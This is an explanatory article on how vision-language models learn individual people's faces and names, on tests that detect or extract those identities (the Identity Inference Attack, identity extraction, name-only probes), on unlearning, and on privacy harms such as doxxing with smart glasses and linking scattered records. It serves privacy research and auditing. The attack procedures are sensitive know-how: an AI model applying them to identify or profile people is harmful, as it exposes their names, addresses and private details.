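# How vision-language models represent individual people, and whether a person can be removed

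## What does it mean for a model to know a person?

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes both images and text. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures and the text that appeared with them on the web. Many of the pictures show people and much of the text names them, so training also links faces to names, and names to jobs, nationalities and relatives, even if developers don't intend it. Some of those people want their data deleted, and privacy law in the European Union and California supports such requests.

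We say a model "knows" a person when something inside the network, an identity representation, lets the model treat different photographs, names and facts as belonging to one individual. The nature of this representation depends a good deal on the kind of model.

### Models that match pictures with captions

A CLIP-type model has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, here a list of several hundred numbers or more. Training pushes a picture and its caption towards similar vectors. The type is named after CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the web and presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

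Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and scores every image against every caption, which gives an N × N grid. The N entries on the diagonal are the true pairs. Contrastive training raises those scores and lowers the other N² − N. This can teach an encoder to respond to a particular face, even though no part of the procedure is specific to faces. If a few hundred captions contain the same politician's name, and the photographs differ in clothing, lighting and background, they share little except the politician. An encoder that responds to that face will therefore make fewer matching errors than one that does not.

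Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, write the score between an image x and a caption t in a form equivalent to this:

$$s(x,t) = e^{\tau}\,\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

Here f(x) is the image's vector and g(t) the caption's. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The factor in front is a scale that the model learns during training, and OpenAI capped it at 100. To choose among several captions, a softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

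$$p_i = \frac{e^{s(x,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x,t_j)}}$$

For example, the captions might be "a photo of Anna Berg", "a photo of Maria Costa" and "a photo of Ruth Okafor", all invented names, and a photograph might have cosine similarities of 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24 with them. At a scale of 100, the scores are 31, 27 and 24, which give shares of about 98%, 2% and 0.1%. The model seems to have named the face as Anna Berg, but it has only ranked three captions. If the photograph showed a stranger and the similarities were 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17, Anna Berg's caption would still rank first, with a share of about 67%.

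When a model identifies someone by choosing from a list of names, the result depends on which names are on the list. OpenAI tested CLIP on photographs of celebrities, with no training specific to faces, and it picked the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 candidates and 43.3% of the time from 1,000. Random guessing would be right 1% and 0.1% of the time. Hintersdorf and colleagues used this same choice among names to build identity inference, a test for whether someone was in the training data.

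### Models that answer questions about a picture

A generative vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple and much-studied example. Its input could be a press photograph of a football manager and the question "Who is this?"

The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) sets out. CLIP's image encoder turns the patches into 576 vectors. These are not yet in a form that a language model can use, so a projector converts them. In the original LLaVA the projector is a single matrix W:

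$$H = W \cdot Z$$

where Z holds the encoder's output and H the converted vectors. Each converted vector, or visual token, has the same length as the vectors that the language model uses for pieces of words. The visual tokens join the tokens of the question in one sequence, and from there the language model does what it does with any text: it produces the answer one token at a time. If a name comes out, it had to get there from the pixels by way of all three components.

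Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, and then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so any features that distinguish faces in its output must come from CLIP's training. Most of the facts about the manager presumably come from text that the language model was trained on before it was connected to an encoder.

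Later systems keep this plan but separate the roles of the parts less clearly. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a LLaVA projector that uses a small multi-layer network instead of the plain matrix. The open model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) has the same three modules, but its projector compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and the model also feeds features from several depths of the encoder into matching layers of the language model. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, began with a CLIP-style encoder, and according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026) its developers then trained the encoder, projector and language model together. When the parts are trained together like this, we can no longer infer from the training history which part holds which information.

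### Models that draw

An image generator makes a picture from a text description. Most well-known ones are diffusion models. In training, the network learns to remove noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, while a vector encoding of the prompt steers each step. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed version of the picture and then decode the result into pixels. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that the prompt encoding often comes from CLIP's text encoder. A person's name in a prompt may therefore pass through a component that learned the name by matching captions with photographs.

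These types increasingly overlap. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) lists several designs in which one network both reads and generates images, and *SenseNova-U1* (2026) presents a recent example.

### Neurons, features and directions

These networks consist of layers of units called neurons, and the number a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as a beard, a stadium, or perhaps a particular singer. The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature, and some neurons come close. Hintersdorf and colleagues cite work by Goh and colleagues (2021), who found a neuron in CLIP that responds to pictures of Jesus Christ. It also responds to crosses and crowns of thorns, so even this neuron is not specific to one person.

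A feature often corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed set of weights over many neurons. The feature's strength is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight. With three neurons and the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), activations of (3, 4, 7) give 5, and activations of (4, −3, 7) give 0. All three neurons are active in both cases, but the feature is present only in the first. Switching off neurons to delete a person could also damage other features, because each neuron may carry part of many features.

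### Four abilities that go under one word

People who say that a model knows someone may mean that it can tell that two photographs show the same person, name that person, recall facts about them, or draw their likeness. A model can have some of these abilities without the others.

A model can match two photographs of the same person without knowing the person's name. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) used only the image encoders of existing models and compared the vectors of two face photographs by cosine similarity. They set the threshold so that 1% of pairs showing different people passed as matches. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of web photographs, the best encoder, a large open version of CLIP, then matched 96.77% of the pairs showing the same person. When the photographs were taken 30 years apart,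 the same encoder matched only 20.83%. It is unclear how much of this ability is general skill with faces and how much is familiarity with particular people, since people whose photographs are on the web may well be in the training data.

A model may not use all the identity information in its image encoder when it answers a question. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked complete generative models whether two images showed the same person. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters scored exactly 50% on the same set of faces, which is what a model gets by giving one answer to every pair. Yet Sony and colleagues measured a true-match rate of 91.73% for that model's image encoder, equivalent to about 95% accuracy on an evenly split set. Qwen2-VL-7B reached 93.28% when asked in words, and a specialised face-recognition network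 reached 99.83%. A model can also perform better in words than its encoder's score would suggest. InternVL3-38B scored 90.10% in words, although comparing its encoder's vectors by cosine similarity matched only 47.50% of true pairs. Cosine similarity is a crude probe, and a low score does not prove that the information is missing.

To name someone from their face, a model needs a link between the face and the name, but it can match two photographs of the person without one. A model can also have the link and still fail to produce the name. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied four current models that write out reasoning before they answer. They chose questions that a model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, then inserted a distinctive visual clue into a failed attempt, just before the first wrong guess. This raised the rate of correct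 answers by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, while a general description of the image raised it by 2.1 points. A single failure to name someone is thus weak evidence that the name is gone. The study covered entities of all kinds, and in one example a pair of keys identifies Saint Peter in a painting. A shirt number might similarly identify a living person, so a correct name doesn't prove that the model used the face.

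Recalling facts about a person is a further step beyond recognising them. On a set of 1,257 questions about pictured entities, Min and colleagues found that 76.3% of the models' errors came from misrecognising the entity. When given the name instead of the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those failed questions correctly, so they usually had the facts but could not retrieve them from the image. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) reports the same kind of gap across models of different designs and sizes. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) tested only entities that a model had already named correctly from the picture, and still found lower accuracy on facts with the picture than with the written name.

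To draw a likeness, a model has to go from a name to a face. A plain text-to-image generator doesn't take photographs as input, so it cannot name anyone, however well it draws them. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) compared training photographs with faces generated by versions of Stable Diffusion. The similarity was close to zero for people with few training images, and it rose with the number of images.

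Since the abilities use different routes through a model, an edit can block one and leave another open. If only the image encoder is changed, the language model may still produce the facts when someone types the name, and if only the language model is changed, the encoder's vectors will still match the person's photographs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* by teaching existing models fictitious identities, which are invented people with generated faces and profiles. In one small model, three variants of a removal method cut recall of the targets' attributes from 98.57% to between 32% and 42%. After the same edits, the rate at which the model correctly matched two observations of the same target rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5%. A general drift towards answering "yes" probably explains part of this rise, because every pair in the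 test was a true match and the rate also went up for people whom nobody had tried to remove.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, without fully retraining it. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed. The retain set is the data on which the model should perform as well as before. For example, *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 500 photographs of each of ten celebrities, with three celebrities in the forget set and seven in the retain set.

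Sun and colleagues state the goal as two conditions. Let M be the original model, M′ the edited one, Q<sub>u</sub> a set of questions about the person u, and Q<sub>ū</sub> a set of questions about everyone else:

$$\mathrm{Rec}(M', Q_u)\ \text{is low}, \qquad \mathrm{Util}(M', Q_{\bar{u}}) \approx \mathrm{Util}(M, Q_{\bar{u}})$$

Rec measures how much a questioner can still recover about the person, and Util measures how well the model does on the other people. Lin and colleagues add that the model should also keep its general skill with images and text. Removing the person is trivial if nothing else has to be preserved, and an untouched model preserves everything else. When Lin and colleagues tried gradient ascent, which amounts to running training in reverse on the forget set, the model afterwards never named the three targets or the other seven people when asked who was in the picture.

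An unlearned model is usually compared with a model trained from scratch on everything except the person's data. The retrained model cannot carry any influence from that data, so unlearning succeeds to the extent that nobody can tell the two models apart. The retrained model may still answer some questions about the person correctly, since some attributes, such as gender, are easy to guess. Before Sun and colleagues taught their smallest model anything about the invented people, it already gave the expected answer to 15.24% of the questions about their attributes. An unlearned model that scored well below that level would show a trace of the removal.

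For an invented person, the reference model is easy to obtain because it is the model before it was trained on that person. For a real person, obtaining it means repeating the original training without them. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs for 32 passes, or 12.8 billion presentations of a pair, and a developer would have to repeat that for each request or batch of requests. A generative model built on the encoder would need its later training stages redone as well. The developer would also first have to find every picture and text about the person, including photographs with no name attached. Few developers of large models are likely to do this for one individual, so in practice researchers edit the trained model and try to estimate how far it is from what retraining would have produced.

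A removal method can suppress an answer, which stops the model from giving it, or erase it, which removes the information from which anyone could recover it. Sun and colleagues took facts about their invented people that a 4-billion-parameter model could give in both directions, from person to attribute and from attribute to person, and applied a removal method to the language side of the model. The edited model gave the right attribute for a person only 40% of the time, but it still gave the right person for an attribute every time. The edit had suppressed many of the answers in one direction, while the association behind them was still in the weights. A test that asked only for the attribute would have counted those answers as forgotten.

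## How can an outsider tell which people a model has learned?

Someone who wants to be removed from a model first needs to know whether it has learned them. Developers usually keep their training data private, and even an open dataset of several hundred million pictures is hard to search for one face. Researchers have therefore devised tests that use only the model.

### The Identity Inference Attack

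The best-known test for CLIP-type models is the Identity Inference Attack of Hintersdorf and colleagues. Security researchers use "attack" for any method that draws information out of a model without its owner's help, and the person running it may simply want to check on their own data. The tester needs some photographs of a person, the person's name, and a way to get match scores from the model. The procedure has five steps:

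1. The tester puts the true name on a list with 999 others. Hintersdorf and colleagues made these by randomly combining common American first names and surnames.
2. Each name goes into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of X", "a person named X" and "X at a gala".
3. The model scores every photograph against every caption. For a given photograph and template, the name with the highest score wins.
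4. For each template, the tester takes the name that won on the most photographs.
5. If this is the true name for at least τ templates, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues set τ to 1, so one template is enough.

In symbols, with s the score from the previous section, x<sub>m</sub> a photograph and t<sub>n</sub>(z) template n filled with the name z:

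$$\hat z_{m,n}=\arg\max_{z}\; s\big(x_m,\,t_n(z)\big),\qquad S=\sum_{n=1}^{21}\mathbf{1}\big[z_n^{*}=z_{\text{real}}\big]$$

Here z\*<sub>n</sub> is the most frequent winner for template n, and the test is positive if S ≥ τ.

This test can come out positive by luck. If the model has never learned the person and treats the true name like the other 999, it will pick the right name for a single photograph one time in 1,000. Hintersdorf and colleagues raise this probability to the power k for k photographs, which makes three lucky matches a one-in-a-billion event. But that assumes the photographs are independent, and they all show the same face. If the model matches a stranger's first photograph to some name on the list, it may well match the second to the same name.

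A more cautious calculation avoids this assumption. One name wins each template, and if the true name has no advantage, it wins with probability 1/1,000, however strongly the photographs agree with each other. The test has 21 templates and needs one success, so

$$P(S\ge 1)\;\le\;21\times\frac{1}{1000}=2.1\%$$

Requiring τ templates lowers this bound to 2.1%/τ. A false alarm is therefore unlikely, but not as unlikely as one in a billion. The bound assumes that the true name has no advantage over the other names on the list, but sometimes it does, such as when it is the only one that fits the person's apparent origin.

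### What the attack found

Hintersdorf and colleagues ran the test on three CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M, an open set of 400 million image–text pairs. They searched all the captions for names to establish who was in the data. All 507 celebrities in their first pool appeared, so they added 18 European actors to find people who didn't, and eight of those were missing. They then dropped everyone who appeared 300 times or more, which left 144 members and eight non-members.

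With 30 photographs per person, the attack identified more than 69% of the members on every model. On the largest model, it identified about three in five of the people who had only 25 to 50 images among the 400 million pairs. It produced no false positives, but the test included only eight non-members, too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. Even if the true rate were 31%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false positives among eight people.

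The second experiment gave firmer evidence because the researchers controlled the training data. They started from Conceptual Captions, 2.8 million image-caption pairs whose makers had replaced names with words like "actor". They added named pictures of 100 celebrities, left out another 100, and trained 18 models, with between 1 and 75 pictures per celebrity. At 75 pictures, the attack identified over 95% of the celebrities included in training, with a false-positive rate below 1.8%, within the 2.1% bound. At ten pictures, it identified about two in three.

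With only a single picture of each person in the training data, it still found 24.9% of them on one of the models, which is far above chance. But the model was trained on that picture and its caption 50 times, because training made 50 passes over the data. OpenAI used a similar number of passes, 32, for the original CLIP.

Comparing the two datasets also suggests that detecting a person depends more on the number of pictures of them than on their share of the data. Ten pictures in 2.8 million is the same share as about 1,400 in 400 million, but 25 to 50 were enough for a similar detection rate in the model trained on LAION.

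### A harder test, and names nobody supplied

Webster and Furon (2025) repeated the attack on a much larger scale in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*. They used VGGFace2, which contains roughly 8,000 named people with several hundred photographs each on average. About 7,000 had names that appeared more than ten times in the captions of LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion image-caption pairs. The other 1,000 or so served as non-members. They also collected about a million names of living people from English Wikipedia to use as wrong answers.

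The researchers had enough non-members to fix the false-positive rate in advance and then measure how many members the test found. They tested the original attack and two versions with more names and a single template, keeping the number of model queries the same. The ranges below cover four CLIP-type models.

| Version of the test | Members found at 0.25% false positives | Members found at 1% false positives |
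|---|---|---|
| 1,000 names, 20 templates | 13.5–21.4% | 44.6–55.4% |
| 20,000 names, 1 template | 22.9–36.0% | 55.8–60.1% |
| About a million names, 1 template, 10 photographs | 25.1–36.4% | 52.8–60.8% |

On a larger and more varied group, the original attack finds about half the members at a 1% false-positive rate, and a fifth or fewer at 0.25%. The 0.25% results are shaky, since 0.25% of 1,000 people is only two or three.

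The reliability of a positive result also depends on the proportion of members in the group being tested. Suppose a test finds 60% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. In a group like VGGFace2, where seven in eight people are members, a positive result is right 99.8% of the time. If only one person in 100 were a member, it would be right 38% of the time. A private individual is probably closer to the second case than the celebrities in these studies are.

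In the tests so far, the tester already knows the name. Webster and Furon also studied identity extraction, where the tester has only photographs and wants the model to supply the name. They compared all the candidate names in the same way, but accepted the top name only if its score exceeded the second-highest by a large enough ratio. This helped because wrong answers tended to occur when several names had close scores, often because they shared a first name or surname.

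Researchers extracted 32.5% of the identities from the most exposed model, with 99.5% of the names correct. Another large model trained on the same data yielded only 0.65% at that precision, but 38.6% when they allowed one name in 20 to be wrong. With ten photographs per person instead of hundreds, the share extracted from the most exposed model fell from 32.5% to 18.7%.

The need to reject strangers explains part of the gap between these rates and the high accuracies often quoted for CLIP. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) tested CLIP with and without strangers, using the same 500 celebrities. When the right name was always on the list, CLIP chose it 88.7% of the time. When half the celebrities were left off the list and the threshold was set to accept only 1% of their photographs, CLIP accepted and correctly named 55.5% of the photographs of the rest.

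Webster and Furon then removed the candidate list. In one version, they trained a language model separately for each person to write captions that scored highly against that person's photographs. The early captions for John Kerry described other American politicians. Captions generally settled on the right profession and then varied mostly in the name. For 9% to 13% of people, depending on the CLIP-type model, the correct name appeared in at least one of roughly 50 attempts.

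In another version, Webster and Furon showed a generative vision-language model one photograph of each person and collected about ten guesses at the name. The guesses included the right name for 52.5% of 4,000 people with GPT-4o, 33.5% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 22.8% with Qwen2-72B and 8.4% with Pixtral-12B. Many of the other guesses were made up. After checking the guesses against a CLIP-type model and discarding enough that 95% of the rest were correct, they had names for 22.3% of the people with GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024, so current ones may do considerably better or worse.

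### Models trained on blurred faces

One way to keep models from learning people from photographs is to blur the faces before training. *DataComp* (2023) introduced a very large open collection of image–text pairs, with download software that detected and blurred faces by default. The blurring had a negligible effect on the accuracy of models trained on the data. The developers also tested the detector on FairFace, a set of face photographs from different demographic groups, and it found the central face in every image.

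Webster and Furon could still extract names from models trained on DataComp. At 95% precision, they extracted 29.8% of identities from the larger of two such models, compared with 38% to 47% from models trained on the unblurred LAION-2B. They then tested which part of the photograph mattered by either cropping the test pictures tightly to the face or heavily blurring the face and leaving the rest. The table gives the share of names extracted at 95% precision.

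| Model | Original photograph | Tight face crop | Face blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14, trained on LAION-2B | 44.78% | 25.91% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14, trained on DataComp | 36.25% | 2.11% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B-16, trained on DataComp | 6.14% | 6.14% | 0.51% |

The second row is the interesting one. With only the face left, this model nearly stops naming people, so it seems to have relied heavily on hair, clothing or background. But it also fails when the face alone is blurred, and blurred faces are what it should have seen in training. If it had learned people purely from their surroundings, it should have coped well with such pictures. The likeliest explanation is that it learned something from faces too, and needs both parts to single out one person. (A tight crop is also an unusual kind of picture, as the fall in the first row shows, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with identity.)

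Webster and Furon think the blurring was probably too weak. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the collection behind DataComp, found that the blurring also missed many faces. Even a small share of missed faces could matter, since a model can learn someone from a few dozen pictures. The captions also kept people's names. The audit found about 113,000 samples that mentioned celebrities, covering 45,829 different people.

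### Tests that need only a name

All of these tests require photographs, which a person worried about privacy may not want to upload. Image generators can be tested without them, because the model itself produces the pictures. But a generator draws a plausible face for any name, whether or not it has learned that person. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect which people a generator has learned without knowing what they look like.

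They generate four pictures from the same name and turn each face into a vector with a face-recognition network. If the model has learned a particular person, the four faces should look alike. If it is making somebody up, they should vary. The measure of this is the dispersion δ, the average squared distance of the vectors e<sub>i</sub> from their mean ē. Since every vector has length 1, it simplifies:

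$$\delta=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2 = 1-\lVert\bar e\rVert^2$$

δ is 0 for four identical faces and 0.75 for four completely unrelated ones, whose vectors are at right angles. A second measure tests whether the average face resembles the average face for another name, which often happens when the generator defaults to a stock face.

Alper and colleagues tried this on 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from stars to the fairly obscure, and paired each real name with an altered one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. On Stable Diffusion XL, the two measures together distinguished real names from altered ones with 79% accuracy, and with 90% accuracy for the more famous half of the people. For the least famous tenth, the results were close to chance on all four generators they tested, as expected if the generators never learned those people. The method worked less well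 on the other three generators, two of which, from the Flux family, also reproduced celebrities less faithfully. Alper and colleagues advise against treating the result for a single name as conclusive.

*Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for CLIP-type models that also needs only the person's name. The test starts with random noise in place of an image and adjusts it until its vector is as close as possible to the name's vector, then repeats this from many different starting points. If the model has linked the name to a face, the resulting vectors should be closer to the name's vector, and to one another, than they are for random strings of letters, which have no face linked to them.

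This method separated 100 celebrities in the training data from 100 others with 90% to 95% accuracy on two CLIP-type models with an older kind of image encoder (a ResNet). Accuracy fell to 68–69%, compared with 50% for guessing, on a vision transformer, the kind of encoder that most current systems use. The method requires access to the model's gradients, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's website.

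Accuracy in these results was almost the same whether a celebrity had one training picture or 75. This is puzzling because Hintersdorf and colleagues, on similar models, saw detection rise from about a quarter to over 95% with more pictures. Cheng and colleagues also reran the Identity Inference Attack with three photographs per person. It found only 37% to 40% of the members, and the number of training pictures again made hardly any difference. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is probably safer to rely on the earlier study by Hintersdorf and colleagues for how the number of training pictures affects learning.

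### Who gets learned, and by which models

Other evidence supports the view that exposure strongly affects whether a model learns a person. Rubab and colleagues grouped the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild by how many photographs each had in that dataset, a rough proxy for their presence on the web. CLIP named 16.0% of the test photographs correctly for people with one photograph, 39.4% for those with four to ten, and 87.1% for those with more than 50. For image generators, Alper and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.53 between a person's Wikipedia page views and how closely the generated faces resembled that person.

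Models may also fail to recognise people who are famous in only one country. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* (2025), the best model scored 93% at naming international celebrities, but no model scored above 18% for German ones. Tests on Hollywood actors are therefore likely to overstate how well a model recognises other public figures, let alone private people.

Model size has a less consistent effect. Hintersdorf and colleagues identified more of the people in LAION-400M when they tested larger models, but size made no noticeable difference on the small dataset. Webster and Furon saw no clear relationship between size and extraction. At 99.5% precision, they extracted more names from their smallest model trained on LAION-2B than from several much larger models. A larger model may have more capacity to learn rarely seen people, but the training data and method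 can easily outweigh that.

Differences between model families are easier to see. On Rubab and colleagues' set of 500 celebrities, CLIP named 88.7%, MetaCLIP, which is similar but trained on different data, named 70.1%, and SigLIP, which differs in both training data and training objective, named 47.0%. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) found that a model trained on video was much worse at identifying celebrities than CLIP, which reached 86%. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5, a recent family of generative models, fails on most celebrities. The 14-billion-parameter version named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures of each, but Cristiano Ronaldo in only one of four.

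### How good are these models at faces?

A model's ability to name people may partly reflect how well it tells faces apart in general. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel ran their face-matching test on six benchmarks of 6,000 pairs each. The best open generative model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, while a specialised network averaged 97.3%. The gap was wider for photographs taken 30 years apart, with scores of 66.0% and 98.3%.

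Larger models weren't reliably better here either. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 66.9% with 3 billion parameters, 76.6% with 7 billion and 70.3% with 32 billion. Accuracy also varied between demographic groups. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 76.7% on pairs of white faces and 60.4% on pairs of African faces, while the specialised network scored 99.3% and 98.3%.

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested newer models on pairs of face pictures taken with different kinds of camera. At a threshold that accepted 1% of pairs showing different people, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 85.7% of pairs showing the same person when one picture was in ordinary light and the other in near infrared. Two specialised networks recognised all of them. On a second dataset of the same type, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised only 35.1%. With thermal images it recognised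 4%, though an ordinary face recogniser also did poorly, at 30.3%.

The people in these infrared datasets were mostly research volunteers and probably not famous, so the results reflect general skill with faces rather than familiarity with particular people. They suggest that open generative models are still poor substitutes for a face-recognition system for matching strangers. That weakness does little to protect someone whom a model has learned by name. A model trained on the web may already have linked that person's face to their name, whereas a face-recognition system can name only people whom somebody has added to its gallery.

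### Right names for the wrong reasons

A correct name doesn't always mean that the model has learned the person. The first alternative is that it guessed from appearance. If the photographs show a woman and half the names on the list are male, a model that rules out the male names has a one in 500 chance of picking hers. If she looks Korean and hers is the only Korean name, the model could pick it every time without any photographs of her in its training data. This is a real concern for the test by Hintersdorf and colleagues, because the names they used were American. However, the eight Europeans who were not in the training data presumably had names that stood out, and the attack still did not flag them.

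Webster and Furon suspect that such guesses caused false positives in their rerun of the original attack. The attack did improve when they offered 20,000 more varied names, but they reduced the number of templates at the same time, so the names may not explain all of the improvement. A tester can lower the risk of false positives by choosing wrong answers that resemble the true name in gender and origin.

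A model can also get a name from the photograph's context, and the tight crops show that some models depend on what surrounds the face. But Rubab and colleagues have good evidence that CLIP also links names to faces themselves. They took vectors from face-recognition networks, which are trained only to tell faces apart, and converted them into CLIP's format with a single matrix fitted on other people. With the best of these networks, comparing the converted vectors with CLIP's text vectors for 500 names gave the right name for 63% of the photographs, against 0.2% by chance. Clothes and backgrounds can hardly explain this result, because face-recognition vectors contain little information about them.

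Researchers usually decide who was in the training data by searching captions for names, which can mislabel people. A non-member called Michael Jordan would count as a member because of the basketball player, and the attack would be marked wrong for correctly classifying him as a non-member. Captions may also refer to a member only by a nickname or stage name. The search would then miss that person, and a correct detection would count as a false positive.

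A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. All these tests look for a link between a face and a name, so they can miss a person whose pictures entered the training data without their name. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that the face might instead be linked to a job, a home town or a social media username. Some generative models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in Webster and Furon's study, also refuse direct requests to name people in photographs. InternVL3.5 answered that it did not know for two of the four pictures of Ronaldo, and nobody can tell from that answer alone whether it had never learned his face or had learned not to name him.

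## What harm can follow, and what do providers do short of erasure?

A model that has learned someone's face harms them only when somebody uses it. Many harmful uses also work on people the model has never learned, because the user can supply a photograph or a document. Erasure removes only information stored in the model's weights, so whether it prevents a particular harm depends on where the information comes from.

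| Harm | What the model must have learned | What a user can supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a stranger from a photograph | A link between the face and the name | A collection of named faces to search |
| Linking scattered images and records into a profile | Facts tied to the person's name or face | The images and records |
| Stating false facts about a real person | Nothing about that person | A document that the model misreads |
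| Making fake or sexual images of someone | The person's likeness, if the request gives only a name | A photograph |

### Naming a stranger

If a model has learned to recognize a person, one photograph may be enough to get their name. For everyone else, the name has to come from outside the model. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) describes how two Harvard students identified strangers this way in 2024. They photographed people with Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, searched for the faces on PimEyes, a face search engine, and looked up other details in public databases. This gave them names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses, and several of the strangers confirmed the details in conversation. The link between face and name came from the search engine, so erasing these people from a vision-language model would not have protected them.

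NameTag, a face-recognition feature Meta has developed for the glasses, also relies on a collection of faces. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* explains how the unreleased code works. One small model detects a face, another crops it, and a third turns it into a faceprint, a list of numbers that identifies the face. The app compares the faceprint with those stored on the phone and notifies the wearer if it finds a match. It saves cropped images of the faces it cannot match.

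An operator can delete one person's faceprint from such a collection without changing the others. Meta announced in 2021 that it would delete more than a billion faceprints of Facebook users. Model weights have no separate entry for each person, so removing someone from them is a research problem.

Meta knew the feature was contentious. An internal document from May 2025, seen by The New York Times and quoted in Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses*, mentions "safety and privacy risks" and a plan to offer the feature first at a conference for blind people. When the plan became public in February 2026, EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to block it. In June, WIRED found the feature's code in an app with more than 50 million downloads. Meta removed the code a day later and called the feature exploratory,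 according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). By July, Meta's technology chief was again talking about possible uses, including help for people with impaired vision, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*.

### Linking scattered records

A medical report, a photograph and a vehicle licence may each reveal little, but together they can show where a patient lives. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can make such connections. It uses 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written profile, with matching details across the documents. The full benchmark has 1,119 images and 7,414 questions in English and Chinese, and covers 36 kinds of private information.

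Four of its nine tasks test perception. The model has to recognise direct identifiers such as names and faces, recognise indirect ones such as health details, copy out private information exactly, and mark where it appears in the image. The other five test reasoning:

- **Cross-validation:** decide whether two images concern the same person.
- **Single-step reasoning:** infer one fact about a person from another.
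- **Chained reasoning:** follow a trail through several documents, for instance from the date of an ultrasound scan to the patient's name and then to their home address.
- **Re-identification:** match known details to the right person, such as a separate face picture to one of several supplied identities.
- **Cross-modal association:** connect an image with a text, such as a bank card with one of four written profiles.

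Sun and colleagues tested more than 50 models and counted a refusal as a failure. The table gives results for six of them on the reasoning tasks.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Refusal rate | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 1% | 88% |
| Llama-4 | 84% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 4% | 87% |
| QvQ-72B | 63% | 9% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 45% | 91% |

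The two OpenAI models have the lowest overall scores but the highest accuracy when they answer. They probably have much the same ability as the others but refuse more often, although the questions they answered may have been easier. GPT-5 also refused more often when it reasoned for longer. Its refusal rate rose from 30% at the lowest of three reasoning settings to 68% at the highest, while its score fell from 50% to 10%. Refusals explain only part of that fall, because GPT-5 would have scored about 29% if it had still got 91% right on the 32% of questions it answered.

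The people in MultiPriv are invented, so no model could have learned about them in training. All the information about them came from the supplied files, and erasure cannot prevent a model from using those files. For a real person, a model could add facts from its weights to those in the files, but MultiPriv does not test this.

The scores probably overstate what would happen with real records, because the researchers built the documents to fit together. Some tasks are also closer to clerical work than to recognising anyone. In the bank card example, the model only has to read a number and find it in a list. Qwen3-VL-32B extracted 77% of the details in English identity documents exactly, but only 20% of those about places and journeys, where the images were more varied.

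### False facts

A model can state something false about a person it has never learned. When Webster and Furon asked generative models to guess who was in a photograph, many of the names were made up. A made-up name may belong to a real person, who is then wrongly connected with whatever the picture shows.

Errors in linking records can have a similar effect. Qwen3-VL was wrong on about 12% of the reasoning questions it answered in MultiPriv. With real files, some such errors would attach one person's diagnosis or address to somebody else.

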